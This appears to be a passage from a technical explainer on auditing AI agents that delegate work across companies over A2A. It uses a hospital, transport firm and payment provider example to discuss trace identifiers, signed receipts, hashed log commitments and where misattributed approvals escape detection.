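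The tests did not cover delegation between companies, which is harder. When the transport firm's agent reports a task as authorization-required, the hospital knows only that the agent has reported a pause, and other actions in the same step may still be running at the firm. SoundGate would have to run at each company, and the hospital could not confirm from A2A messages that the firm used it.

### Linking the logs of three companies

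After the nurse approves the fare, three companies have records of it:

| Log | What it contains | Ids in the log |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital | The nurse's request and approval, the messages to the firm | Journey task |
| Transport firm | The vehicle, the driver, the request for payment | Journey task and payment task |
| Payment provider | The debit and the token that allowed it | Payment task |

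The hospital and the provider share no task id, so only the firm's log can connect the approval with the debit. Ghumare points out that an A2A request may reach an agent that then calls MCP servers through a gateway, and that each layer keeps its own log. He recommends recording events under their task and context ids, which works for one hop. A2A also lets a client list its own tasks, so the hospital could recover a lost journey task id from the firm, but it could not list the firm's payment tasks at the provider.

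A trace identifier fills the gap. The booking agent creates this random value when the work begins, and every later program copies it into its requests and logs. An investigator could then search all three logs for the same value. Web software commonly sends the identifier in an HTTP header called `traceparent`. The method depends on every program copying the value correctly, but the firm's agent can drop it or put it on the wrong request, and the value doesn't show who copied it.

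Signed receipts are harder to dispute. After the debit, the payment system could issue a receipt like this and sign it with its private key:

```json
{
  "issuer": "https://payments.example",
  "trace": "a91f-7041",
  "task": "payment-task-83",
  "action": "debit",
  "amount": 340,
  "approval": "hash of the nurse's approval",
  "previous": "hash of the transport firm's payment request"
}
```

The hospital could verify the signature and compute the hash of its own copy of the approval. If the hashes matched, it would have evidence that the provider had linked this approval to this debit. The `previous` field also helps show whether a debit came before or after a cancellation, which is hard to tell from timestamps because clocks at two companies can differ by several seconds. If a receipt contains the hash of another signed message, its issuer must have had that message, or at least its hash,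 when it signed the receipt.

A receipt proves that its issuer made a statement and that nobody has changed it since. The statement may still be wrong, and the firm could withhold a receipt that it was supposed to pass on. The hospital can find a missing receipt for a debit by comparing its receipts with its bank statement, but it cannot do the same for a message that disclosed a diagnosis.

### When each log is correct but misleading

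Separate logs are most misleading when an agent uses the authorization context (the user, approval and limits) of a different piece of work. Suppose the transport firm has two journeys in progress for the hospital. The nurse has approved €340 for journey 7041, but nobody has approved anything for journey 7052. The firm's agent mistakenly attaches the approval for journey 7041 to a €310 payment for journey 7052, and the provider's agent makes the debit.

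The payment log contains a valid token, the nurse's identifier and an amount below the approved €340. The hospital's log contains a genuine approval by the same nurse. An auditor who read either log alone would find nothing wrong, and one who compared only the names would conclude that the nurse had approved the €310. The mistake appears only when the journey numbers are compared. The debit would have failed if the token had listed journey 7041 as its only permitted use and the payment system had checked this against the request.

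When an agent uses its own standing credentials, the log has a different gap because it omits whoever the agent acted for. In both cases, each entry should record who requested the action, which agent carried it out, which approval it relied on, and what task the approval was for.

### A full record and an opaque receiver

The hospital would like a record of everything the transport firm's agent did. A complete trace would reveal what opaque execution lets the firm keep private, but a record of only the A2A messages would omit the actions the hospital most wants to check.

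As a compromise, the firm could keep its detailed log and give the hospital a signed hash of each entry as the work progresses. In a dispute, the firm would show the relevant entries to the hospital or an independent auditor, who could confirm that they matched the earlier hashes. The firm should add a random value to each entry before hashing it. Otherwise, the hospital could guess a short entry, such as a price, and test the guess by hashing it. This method detects later changes to the log but not actions the firm never recorded.

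Eon, the cloud data company that passes a user's identity in the context id, also wrote an A2A extension for provenance, which is information about where an answer came from. An agent that doesn't support the extension may leave this information out. Extension data from outside counts as untrusted, so the hospital could use a provenance record from the firm as a lead for an investigation, but would need signatures or a matching entry in another company's log to rely on it as evidence.

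### What two companies could use now

| Mechanism | Use between companies |
|---|---|
| Authorization-required state | Available in A2A 1.0, but the companies must define what an approval means |
| Verifiable-credential extension | Experimental, with a first draft and sample software |
| Task cancellation | Available for the immediate task, if the agent supports it |
| Short-lived tokens | Available, if every service checks the expiry time |
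| Revocation across the chain | VERA is a research design and AAP an individual draft |
| Shared trace identifier | Available, if every company copies and records it |
| Signed receipts | Possible by agreement, with no dedicated field in A2A |
| Eon's provenance extension | One company's extension, which a partner would have to adopt |

The hospital and its partners could already build the €340 approval from an A2A pause, a new token from the hospital's server and a check in the payment system. They could also relay cancellations, as long as the firm's agent waits for the provider's result before reporting the journey as cancelled.
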